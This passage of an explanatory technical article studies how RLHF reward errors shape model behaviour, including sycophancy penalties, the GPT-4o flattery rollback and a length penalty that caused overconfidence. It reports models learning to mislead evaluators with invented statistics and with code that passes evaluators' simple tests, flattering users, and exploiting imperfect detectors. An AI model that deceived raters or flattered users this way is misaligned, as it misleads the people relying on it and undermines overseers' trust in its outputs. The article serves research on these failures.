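Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, and the penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by $e^{-t\lambda}$. The formula gives the value of $\lambda$ that makes these two factors cancel. If training would have reduced agreement without the penalty, the penalty is zero.

With a constant tilt of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 at every strength. If the tilt is −0.85 but a few agreeing answers score very high, as in the table above, the penalty is zero at $t = 1$, 0.53 at $t = 2$ and 1.25 at $t = 4$. A penalty chosen for light training could therefore be far too small for heavy training.

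The correction is minimal in that it only moves probability between the agreeing and the correcting answers. Within each group, the reward ranks the answers as before, so whatever else the reward model has learned still affects training. But the correction doesn't make the policy less sycophantic than it was at the start, so a base policy that endorses a false belief 30% of the time still does so at that rate after training. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper suggests one value for all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps the average rate of agreement steady, but agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

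To apply the penalty, developers must judge whether the user's belief is false and whether the answer endorses it. They can handle the first judgement by training on questions with known answers, though what the policy learns may not carry over to other questions. The second requires an automatic detector of agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and that soft endorsement can be hard to distinguish from neutrality. Any detector will make mistakes, and because it acts as a second proxy reward, a policy trained against it can learn to exploit those mistakes, as it can with the first.

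A detector can reduce sycophancy under fairly light optimisation. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a simple classifier on a reward model's internal activity to recognise sycophantic answers, and subtracted its output from the reward. They asked an open chat model for feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. Best-of-n with up to 32 answers made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion under the original reward, and less under the corrected one. Papadatos and Freedman caution that such classifiers can be brittle. They did not train the policy against the classifier, which would have been more likely to exploit the classifier's errors.

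Other attempts show how imprecise detection limits the benefit. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward to a language model's preferences, using scores for a list of named features. The fitted reward favoured sycophancy even though the written principles guiding those preferences discouraged it. Penalising the sycophancy score made policies less sensitive to users' opinions but didn't eliminate the sensitivity, partly because the grader sometimes gave the more sycophantic of two answers the lower score. A larger penalty can't correct that mistake and may make its effects worse.

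Fein and colleagues tried to remove the preference for agreement from the reward models themselves, with the method they had used for length. Afterwards, all five models favoured wrong suggestions less often on one of the four sets of questions. On school maths, however, the rate for one model rose from 76% to 89%.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. Their proofs assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and they acknowledge that limited data, limited model capacity and other forms of reward hacking could alter the predicted effects. They consider it fairly easy to reduce sycophancy once a reliable detector exists, because training then penalises what the detector measures. They leave open whether their minimal penalty would preserve more of the benefits of preference training than cruder penalties do.

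## Wrong answers that persuade human raters

Raters can often notice that an answer is padded or flattering, but a persuasive wrong answer is harder to catch because it persuades only those who miss the mistake. Optimisation could therefore make answers more convincing without making them more correct, and raters would score this as an improvement. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this effect on two tasks with known correct answers.

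### A reading task and a programming task

The reading task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The programming task used APPS, a collection of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on human judgements of answers and arguments from that task, and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule that imitated how people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule therefore gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest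 APPS tests. Its rewards correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and more closely than true correctness did (0.49).

Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had the passage in front of them but only three minutes per question, and a 5,000-token passage takes about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The students had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

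### More approval without more correct answers

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The paper's abstract reports that false approvals rose by 24.1% in reading and 18.3% in programming. The underlying rates show that these are percentage points, and the relative increases are 59% and 62%. Wen and colleagues calculated the rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increases don't reflect a change in which questions it failed. With the task-specific reward, the readers were wrong more often than chance.

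Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, made more errors on the trained model's answers, so the change doesn't seem to come from a few gullible people. It doesn't seem to come from laziness either. Readers used their full three minutes on answers from both versions of the model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

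Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Correctness then improved, and false approvals rose much less. In programming, this is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The comparison is weaker for reading, because the correctness reward there depended only on the chosen answer and so did not reward better arguments.

### What changed in the answers

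The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and evaluators noticed. After training, it was more convincing. On a question about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained model also picked out real sentences that seemed to support a wrong answer.

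The trained model's arguments also became more consistent. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. The trained model defended the same answer throughout, and its reasoning errors were subtler, such as a wrong claim about cause and effect.

The trained programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied more on running tests. They contained fewer of the obvious faults that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one example, the trained program passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the original, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the original failed the first one.

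Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the evaluators' tests. A simpler explanation is that training on easy tests produces programs that pass other easy tests. Such programs mislead evaluators just as effectively, and the model can learn to write them without predicting anything about the evaluators.

### Objections to the experiment

Wen and colleagues describe their method as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In the reading task, both reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so they could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it against the text.

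The policy also lacked information, because it received only a small fraction of each passage during training. GPT-4o judged that about 86% to 89% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. Such a policy is right about half the time whatever it writes, so it could earn more reward mainly by making its arguments more persuasive.

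They then reran the training with the general reward and gave both models the full passage. This required a newer Llama model that accepts longer inputs. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy now rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose.

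Chandna and colleagues used no human evaluators in their rerun, so they can't say whether the remaining wrong answers had become more persuasive. They also didn't retest the task-specific reward, although it had the same flaw. Their new instructions relied on marks showing whether each quotation matched the passage. These marks directly counter invented evidence and may explain part of the improvement.

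Their objections to the programming task are milder. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense, hard-to-read code. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

In reply, Wen and colleagues said the flawed rewards were part of the design. They described the work as a "model organism", meaning a deliberately constructed example of a problem. They said they had neither told the model to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception. They withheld the passage to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article, as in earlier research where judges knew less than the model. They said that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts even if the leading laboratories can. They maintained that the deception was unintended,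 but accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

The reply's account of intentions is reasonable, but its defence of the experiment's realism is less convincing. The paper never explains that the reward models lacked the passage, which readers would not expect in a standard pipeline. In the earlier research, judges who couldn't read the passage had other help, including opposing arguments and a tool that verified quotations. The human evaluators in this experiment had the passage, so the reward models had less information than the people they stood in for.

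The reading result is therefore best taken as showing what happens when the reward can't check facts and the policy often has no access to them. The size of the effect is weak evidence about RLHF with adequate information. The programming result holds up better, though its reward was a handwritten rule. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in another experiment. After RLHF, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. Unverified claims, empty rhetoric, vague wording and literally true but misleading statements also became more frequent on one of the benchmarks.

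The experiment also doesn't establish where the error originated. The time-limited evaluators judged the answers only after training, so their mistakes can't have caused the policy's behaviour. In the reading task, arguments optimised to score well with a reward model also sounded right to people. Finding out whether raters' own labels are biased in a particular direction requires studying the raters.

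### Confident wording hides errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first had one group of crowdworkers score the overall quality of 900 answers from 1 to 5, and another group mark ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, probably because checking facts takes more effort than noticing a refusal.

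They then used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, marked factual errors. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style of answer | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
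| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' ranking is the exact reverse of the researchers'. The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to score assertive answers as more accurate.

The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so chance could partly explain the differences within their column. They were also testing their own hypothesis, so they weren't neutral judges. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for either problem to explain easily. The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

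Overall quality scores also correlated with assertiveness, at 0.68. Better answers may sound more confident, so this doesn't show that raters reward assertiveness itself. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

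### Familiar wording and less varied answers

Raters can also favour a style without making any factual mistake. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people prefer typical text, meaning text that is familiar and easy to predict. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which human raters had scored correctness and helpfulness separately. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness score, but the one to which a pretrained language model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness score. This held for two different pretrained models.

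The effect on the policy follows from the formula for KL-regularised training. Suppose the reward is true quality $q$ plus a bonus for typicality, measured by the base policy's log-probability with a weight $c$:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + c \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x).$$

Multiplying the base policy by $e^{t\,r}$ then gives

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+ct}\; e^{t\,q(x,y)}.$$

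Any positive $c$ raises the base policy's probabilities to a power greater than one, which concentrates them on whatever was already most likely. Suppose a prompt has three equally good jokes, which the base policy tells 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With $c = 0.5$ and $t = 4$, the power is 3, and the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%. Without the bonus ($c = 0$), the shares would stay the same because the jokes are equally good.

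*Verbalized Sampling* estimates the weight at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with the other. These figures support the direction of the effect, but they can't be used directly in the formula, because they are based on the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the total for the whole answer. The base policy's probabilities then determine which answers gain, so two policies trained on the same labels could narrow towards different answers.

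The typicality bonus is one possible cause of less varied output, and instruction tuning is another. The bonus is not purely an error, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) also cites research in which more random sampling reduced coherence more than it increased novelty. Language models used as judges may share the same bias towards typical text. The same paper describes work by Wataoka and colleagues, who traced judges' apparent preference for their own writing to a preference for text they can easily predict.

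The trained models can still produce much of the variety they seem to have lost. Asking them for several answers with probabilities, instead of a single answer, made their creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

### More labels of the same kind

Collecting more labels cancels out random mistakes but reinforces a mistake that most raters make. The table shows how often a majority vote picks the better of two answers, assuming that raters decide independently.

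| Number of raters | 1 | 5 | 25 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater is right 60% of the time | 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| Each rater is right 40% of the time | 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

A reward model fits the proportion of votes instead of taking a majority, but the outcome is similar. Suppose 60% of raters choose a persuasive wrong answer over a plain correct one. With unlimited data, Bradley-Terry training scores the wrong answer $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points, above the correct one. The standard error of this lead is about 0.20 with 100 votes and 0.02 with 10,000. More labels make the estimate more precise, but it still converges to 0.41 when the lead should be negative. At $t = 4$, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 5. If the base policy gave it 20% of the time, the optimised policy gives it 56%.

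A larger reward model doesn't help either, because the best possible model of these raters would still predict that they prefer the wrong answer 60% of the time. It could make the error worse by learning what makes an argument convincing, whereas a small model might score the two answers about equally. Averaging reward models trained on the same labels preserves the error, and an experiment with a gold reward model can't detect it.

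Agreement between raters does not guarantee that they are right. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers agreed fairly well about factual errors, with a score of 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, warns that annotators can agree unanimously on a wrong answer because of common biases in reasoning or unclear instructions.

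Repeated rounds of feedback can also fail. In the reading experiment, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers the policy gave after it was trained with the task-specific reward. If the same people had labelled answers for the next reward model under the same time limit, most of their labels would have been wrong.

### Raters with more time, evidence or assistance

Correcting such an error requires a different kind of label, and the simplest change is to give raters more time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the reasons raters fall back on superficial features, and recommends letting them answer "unsure" instead of forcing a choice. But more time is expensive and doesn't give raters knowledge they lack, so recent studies have tested giving them help from AI.

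In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked human raters whether each of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models was factually accurate. An AI system that searched the web was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the raters' majority vote. But the raters did better on the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, at 71.3% compared with 60.5%. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the AI verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

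The researchers then gave the raters ten different forms of assistance on the difficult sentences. Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Seeing only search results and quotations from sources helped them when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which implies that the raters were right about roughly 85% of the difficult sentences. But as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of assistance that suggested a verdict became harmful.

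Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used a wider range of problems, including QuALITY questions. They showed people the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a short explanation of each. On the questions where the model was least confident, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people accepting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

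Dividing a question into smaller parts worked better on some tasks. People answered the parts the model was unsure of, and the model combined the results. This raised accuracy on QuALITY by 25 points but made no difference on three tests of detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was behaving deceptively.

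People can catch an assistant's mistakes in some settings. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked court cases against a list of legal requirements. Those with AI help caught most of the assistant's errors and gained more from following its correct advice than they lost from following its incorrect advice, though some over-reliance remained across the requirements.

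All three studies measured accuracy on a fixed set of items, and none trained a policy on the assisted ratings. Training a policy on them would be a harder test, because raters who rely on the same assistant will tend to repeat its mistakes, replacing scattered human errors with shared ones that a policy can learn to exploit. This risk is greatest when the assistant and the policy come from the same model family, because they are then likely to miss the same errors. Giving raters evidence they can check, such as the sources in the Google DeepMind study, should carry less of this risk than giving them a verdict, but a policy could still learn to make false claims for which misleading sources are easy to find.

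## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users can rate answers to their own questions with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whereas most of the raters described so far judged answers to other people's questions. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on these user ratings when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

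### Release and withdrawal

The main sources are two accounts by OpenAI. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement, appeared on 29 April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May with more technical detail.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about a day. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the earlier version back first and that paying users were due to follow on Tuesday.

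One user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the plan "has potential", according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). In an example from Lambert's lecture, a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

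Users shared these conversations because they were striking, and OpenAI gave no figure for how often the model behaved this way. Some of the examples, such as the praise for a bad business idea, are closer to flattery than to endorsing a false belief.

### A reward from users' ratings

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. OpenAI says the choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations) and to how recent the data was, among others. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

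One of the changes added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the total reward gives weight $w$ to user ratings and the rest to the primary signal:

$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}} + w\,r_{\text{user}}.$$

The reward tilts combine in the same proportions, and on the covariance account of sycophancy, the combined reward determines the direction of the error. Suppose the primary signal scores flattering answers 0.5 points lower than others, and user ratings score them 1 point higher. Suppose also that the base policy flatters users 30% of the time and that training has strength $t = 4$.

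| Weight on user ratings | Combined tilt towards flattery | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 5% |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 16% |
| 0.4 | +0.1 | 39% |

The numbers are invented because OpenAI has published neither the weights nor the tilts. At a weight of 0.2, the combined reward still disfavours flattery, but the new version would flatter users about three times as often as one trained without user ratings. The second increase in weight also raises the rate of flattery by about twice as many percentage points as the first. Changes that look harmless in separate tests can therefore do more damage together. This matters because OpenAI tests many adjustments independently before combining them.

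User ratings are attractive as a reward because they come from the people the product is for, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is less informative, since a user who believes a false answer has no reason to mark it down. Users also rate answers that praise or criticise their own ideas, and Shapira and colleagues suspected that sycophancy might be worse in this situation. The ratings are immediate, but the effects of bad advice may take weeks to appear. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

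### Facts and suspicions

OpenAI knows first-hand that it added the reward from user ratings, released several changes together, and had no test for sycophancy among its release checks. Its explanation of why the model became sycophantic is more tentative. In its second account, OpenAI calls the explanation an "early assessment", says that each change "may have played a part", and describes user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift. OpenAI had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence of a broad effect.

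Other accounts are more certain about the cause than this evidence justifies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who draw on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, write that OpenAI's teams "discovered the culprit" and identify it as too much weight on exchanges users had liked, but they don't describe an experiment that isolated this cause. Lambert says that the user signal overpowered the primary rewards, and his intuition is that reinforcement learning will always optimise whichever objective is easiest to improve. This explanation is plausible, and resembles what happened with length in WebGPT's reward model, but OpenAI said only that the primary signal had lost influence.

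### The checks before release

OpenAI ran four kinds of check on a candidate model.

| Check | Result for the April update | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good | No test of sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | No reported obstacle to release | Mostly concerned with malicious users and high-stakes topics |
| A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version | Users liked it | Measured approval, not whether the model had earned it |
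| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off | Sycophancy was not an explicit item to check |

The favourable numbers came partly from selecting among versions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and chose a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety. Four employees told them that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss the problem.

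OpenAI had to decide whether a few subjective impressions from testers were reason enough to hold back an update with good test results. It released the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers were at a disadvantage because they had no sycophancy score to set against the other results. Some were also more concerned about changes in tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's procedures formally treated some safety problems as reasons to block a release, but not problems with a model's personality.

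The A/B test was also a poor check on this reward, because the training rewarded answers that users liked and the test measured the same thing. If users overrate flattery, both measures contain the same error, much as Bai and colleagues' second reward model could share the errors of the first. Choosing the most popular of several versions also adds a little optimisation, like best-of-n applied to whole models instead of answers. The expert testers judged the model by a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than such a small group would usually get.

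### The case as evidence

The complaints began with the release, which is good evidence that the update as a whole made ChatGPT more sycophantic. Users and OpenAI's staff both described excessive validation, so the change also had a clear direction, as expected from a systematic error.

The evidence for any one cause is much weaker. OpenAI changed several things together and reversed them together, so we can't tell from the update or the rollback how much the user ratings contributed. Measuring that would require training two versions that differ only in the user-rating reward and counting the sycophantic answers from each, and OpenAI has not published such a test.

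The reward added in April can't explain all of the sycophancy, because some of it came before that month's update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had included among the recent updates he called "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. Ratings may still have contributed to the earlier sycophancy, since OpenAI said in its first statement that it regularly uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models.

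Lambert treats the incident as a case of overoptimisation. It may have been, but OpenAI released no curves of reward and quality that would show it. The new mixture of rewards could have favoured flattery from the first training step. In that case the reward measured the wrong thing, and stopping earlier would only have produced milder flattery. The A/B results suggest that the model had learned fairly accurately what pleases users. This suggests that the problem was more a gap between users' ratings and the intended behaviour than errors in the reward model's predictions of those ratings.

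It is uncertain whether users reliably reward flattery. Lee (2026), in the Korean article *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes a Stanford study of 2,405 participants, published in Science in March 2026. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they trusted the AI more and were more eager to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, got a different result with 1,500 participants. They compared ordinary chatbots, which already leaned towards the user, with the same chatbots instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbots slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this last difference was only marginally significant.

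These results may be compatible. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the Stanford group compared a sycophantic AI with one designed to avoid sycophancy, so people may like some validation without wanting more and more of it. That would also fit the events of April, when users liked HH in a short test but vocal users soon found it unbearable.

### Changes after the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence of a problem is only qualitative. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes. In its first statement, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to give users more control over the model's personality.

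Rewriting the system prompt was a stopgap. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how developers train models. OpenAI changed the training for GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and used that score as a reward signal.

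On a fixed set of prompts, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, the standard model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. These results are encouraging, particularly the one from real traffic. But the score is another proxy that a model can learn to exploit, and the card doesn't say whether people independently checked the reduction. GPT-5 was also a new model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward.

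The commercial pressure continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon made it warmer. According to an announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

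OpenAI's later safety reports don't always include a sycophancy score. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August 2026 report on ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on sycophancy. The closest measure is a test of emotional reliance in long simulated conversations. The larger model complied with OpenAI's policy in 96.1% of its messages, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor, and OpenAI describes the two as largely comparable. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, but outsiders can't track how it has changed since the 2025 figures.

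### Measurements from 2026

Conlon and Schwardmann made the broadest outside comparison, testing 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading ones as of September 2026. They used 30 decision problems, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. For each problem, they sent every model two opening messages, one from a user leaning each way, and had another language model count the arguments for and against the user's leaning. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments. On average, every model also agreed with users and flattered them. The share of supporting arguments showed no significant trend after 2024, with an estimated change of −0.24 percentage points a year.

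The result doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures for GPT-5, because one company's models can improve without shifting the average, and a slanted choice of arguments is a milder fault than the behaviour of April 2025. It suggests that models from different developers share a tendency to lean towards the user. The measurement can't show whether they acquired it from human preferences, from similar training text or from one another's outputs.

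Other studies are less reassuring. In the Stanford study that Lee describes, people said that a user had acted rightly in 39% of cases, and eleven AI models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. The models sided with the writer in 51% of about 2,000 stories in which most Reddit commenters had blamed the writer. Gubailovsky's Russian news report, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes another Stanford study, which tracked known weaknesses of language models over time. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with users. Whether sycophancy is rising or flat may therefore depend on which form a study measures.

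The results also depend on how researchers access the model. Conlon and Schwardmann used the companies' developer interfaces, with one system prompt for every model, whereas most people use an app with the company's own instructions. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested four assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, on the same 1,000 prompts through both routes and found that social sycophancy differed between the two routes. Scores from the developer interface may therefore not reflect what app users receive.

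A chatbot that favours the user's existing view doesn't necessarily strengthen that view. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants indicated which way they leaned, talked to an ordinary chatbot and then decided. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it, yet participants who had leaned opposite ways ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Their accuracy also improved on problems with a correct answer. This is probably because even slanted advice contained useful information, and because people who expect some flattery discount it. The convergence almost disappeared with the more sycophantic chatbots.

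## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Developers usually correct a reward model one fault at a time. If a policy pads its answers, they penalise length, and if it flatters users, they can penalise agreement, as Shapira and colleagues propose. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study the side effects of such corrections. In their main experiment, a length penalty shortened a model's answers as intended, but the model also got more factual questions wrong and stated slightly more confidence in its answers.

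### Three strengths of penalty

Lamparth and colleagues trained Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chat model against Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each setting for 600 steps with four random seeds.

They then gave the trained models 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, a public dataset, and asked for an answer and the probability that it was correct. Another language model graded the answers. They also used 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. To measure sycophancy, the researchers counted how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it.

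| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Right answers stated more confidently than wrong ones | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
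| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers given up when questioned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. The row below it gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 would mean stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

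Training without a length penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the decline, rather than reinforcement learning itself. At 8 points per 100 tokens, the changes in length, confidence, accuracy and both measures of calibration were statistically significant. At 4 points, only the change in length was clearly significant. MMLU accuracy barely changed, and sycophancy showed no clear trend.

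The model became more overconfident mostly because its accuracy fell. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.24 without a penalty to 0.43 with the heaviest one, and higher confidence accounts for only 0.04 of that increase. The model was wrong far more often but still put its chance of being right at about 84%.

The penalty also had little to correct. Training without it lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because training cut them off at 256. A penalty of 4 points brought the length back to about where it had started, with an uncertain loss of accuracy. Harm was clear only at 8 points, which made answers shorter than before training. The result is therefore stronger evidence against heavy penalties than against ones that just cancel a learned preference for length.

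One small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts are a narrow basis for a general claim. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy under the heaviest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52, which suggests that the four runs differed widely. Lamparth and colleagues did not count refusals. They think refusals are unlikely to explain the decline, but the published figures leave some doubt. Calibration error, as usually calculated, can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy on the same answers, but here the error is 0.41 and the gap is 0.43. Some answers may have lacked a readable probability, in which case bad formatting could account for part of the lost accuracy.

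### Features that move together

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to correlations between features. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty also discourages hedging, and a reward model that scores confident answers higher does not penalise its loss.

A simplified version of their model makes this precise. Let the reward depend on an answer's length $L$, its expressed confidence $C$ and its quality $Q$:

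$$r = a\,L + b\,C + w\,Q.$$

Suppose that among the base policy's answers all three are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Length has a correlation of $\rho_C$ with confidence and $\rho_Q$ with quality, while confidence and quality are unrelated. Ideal KL-regularised training at strength $t$ shifts the average of each feature by $t$ times its covariance with the reward, so

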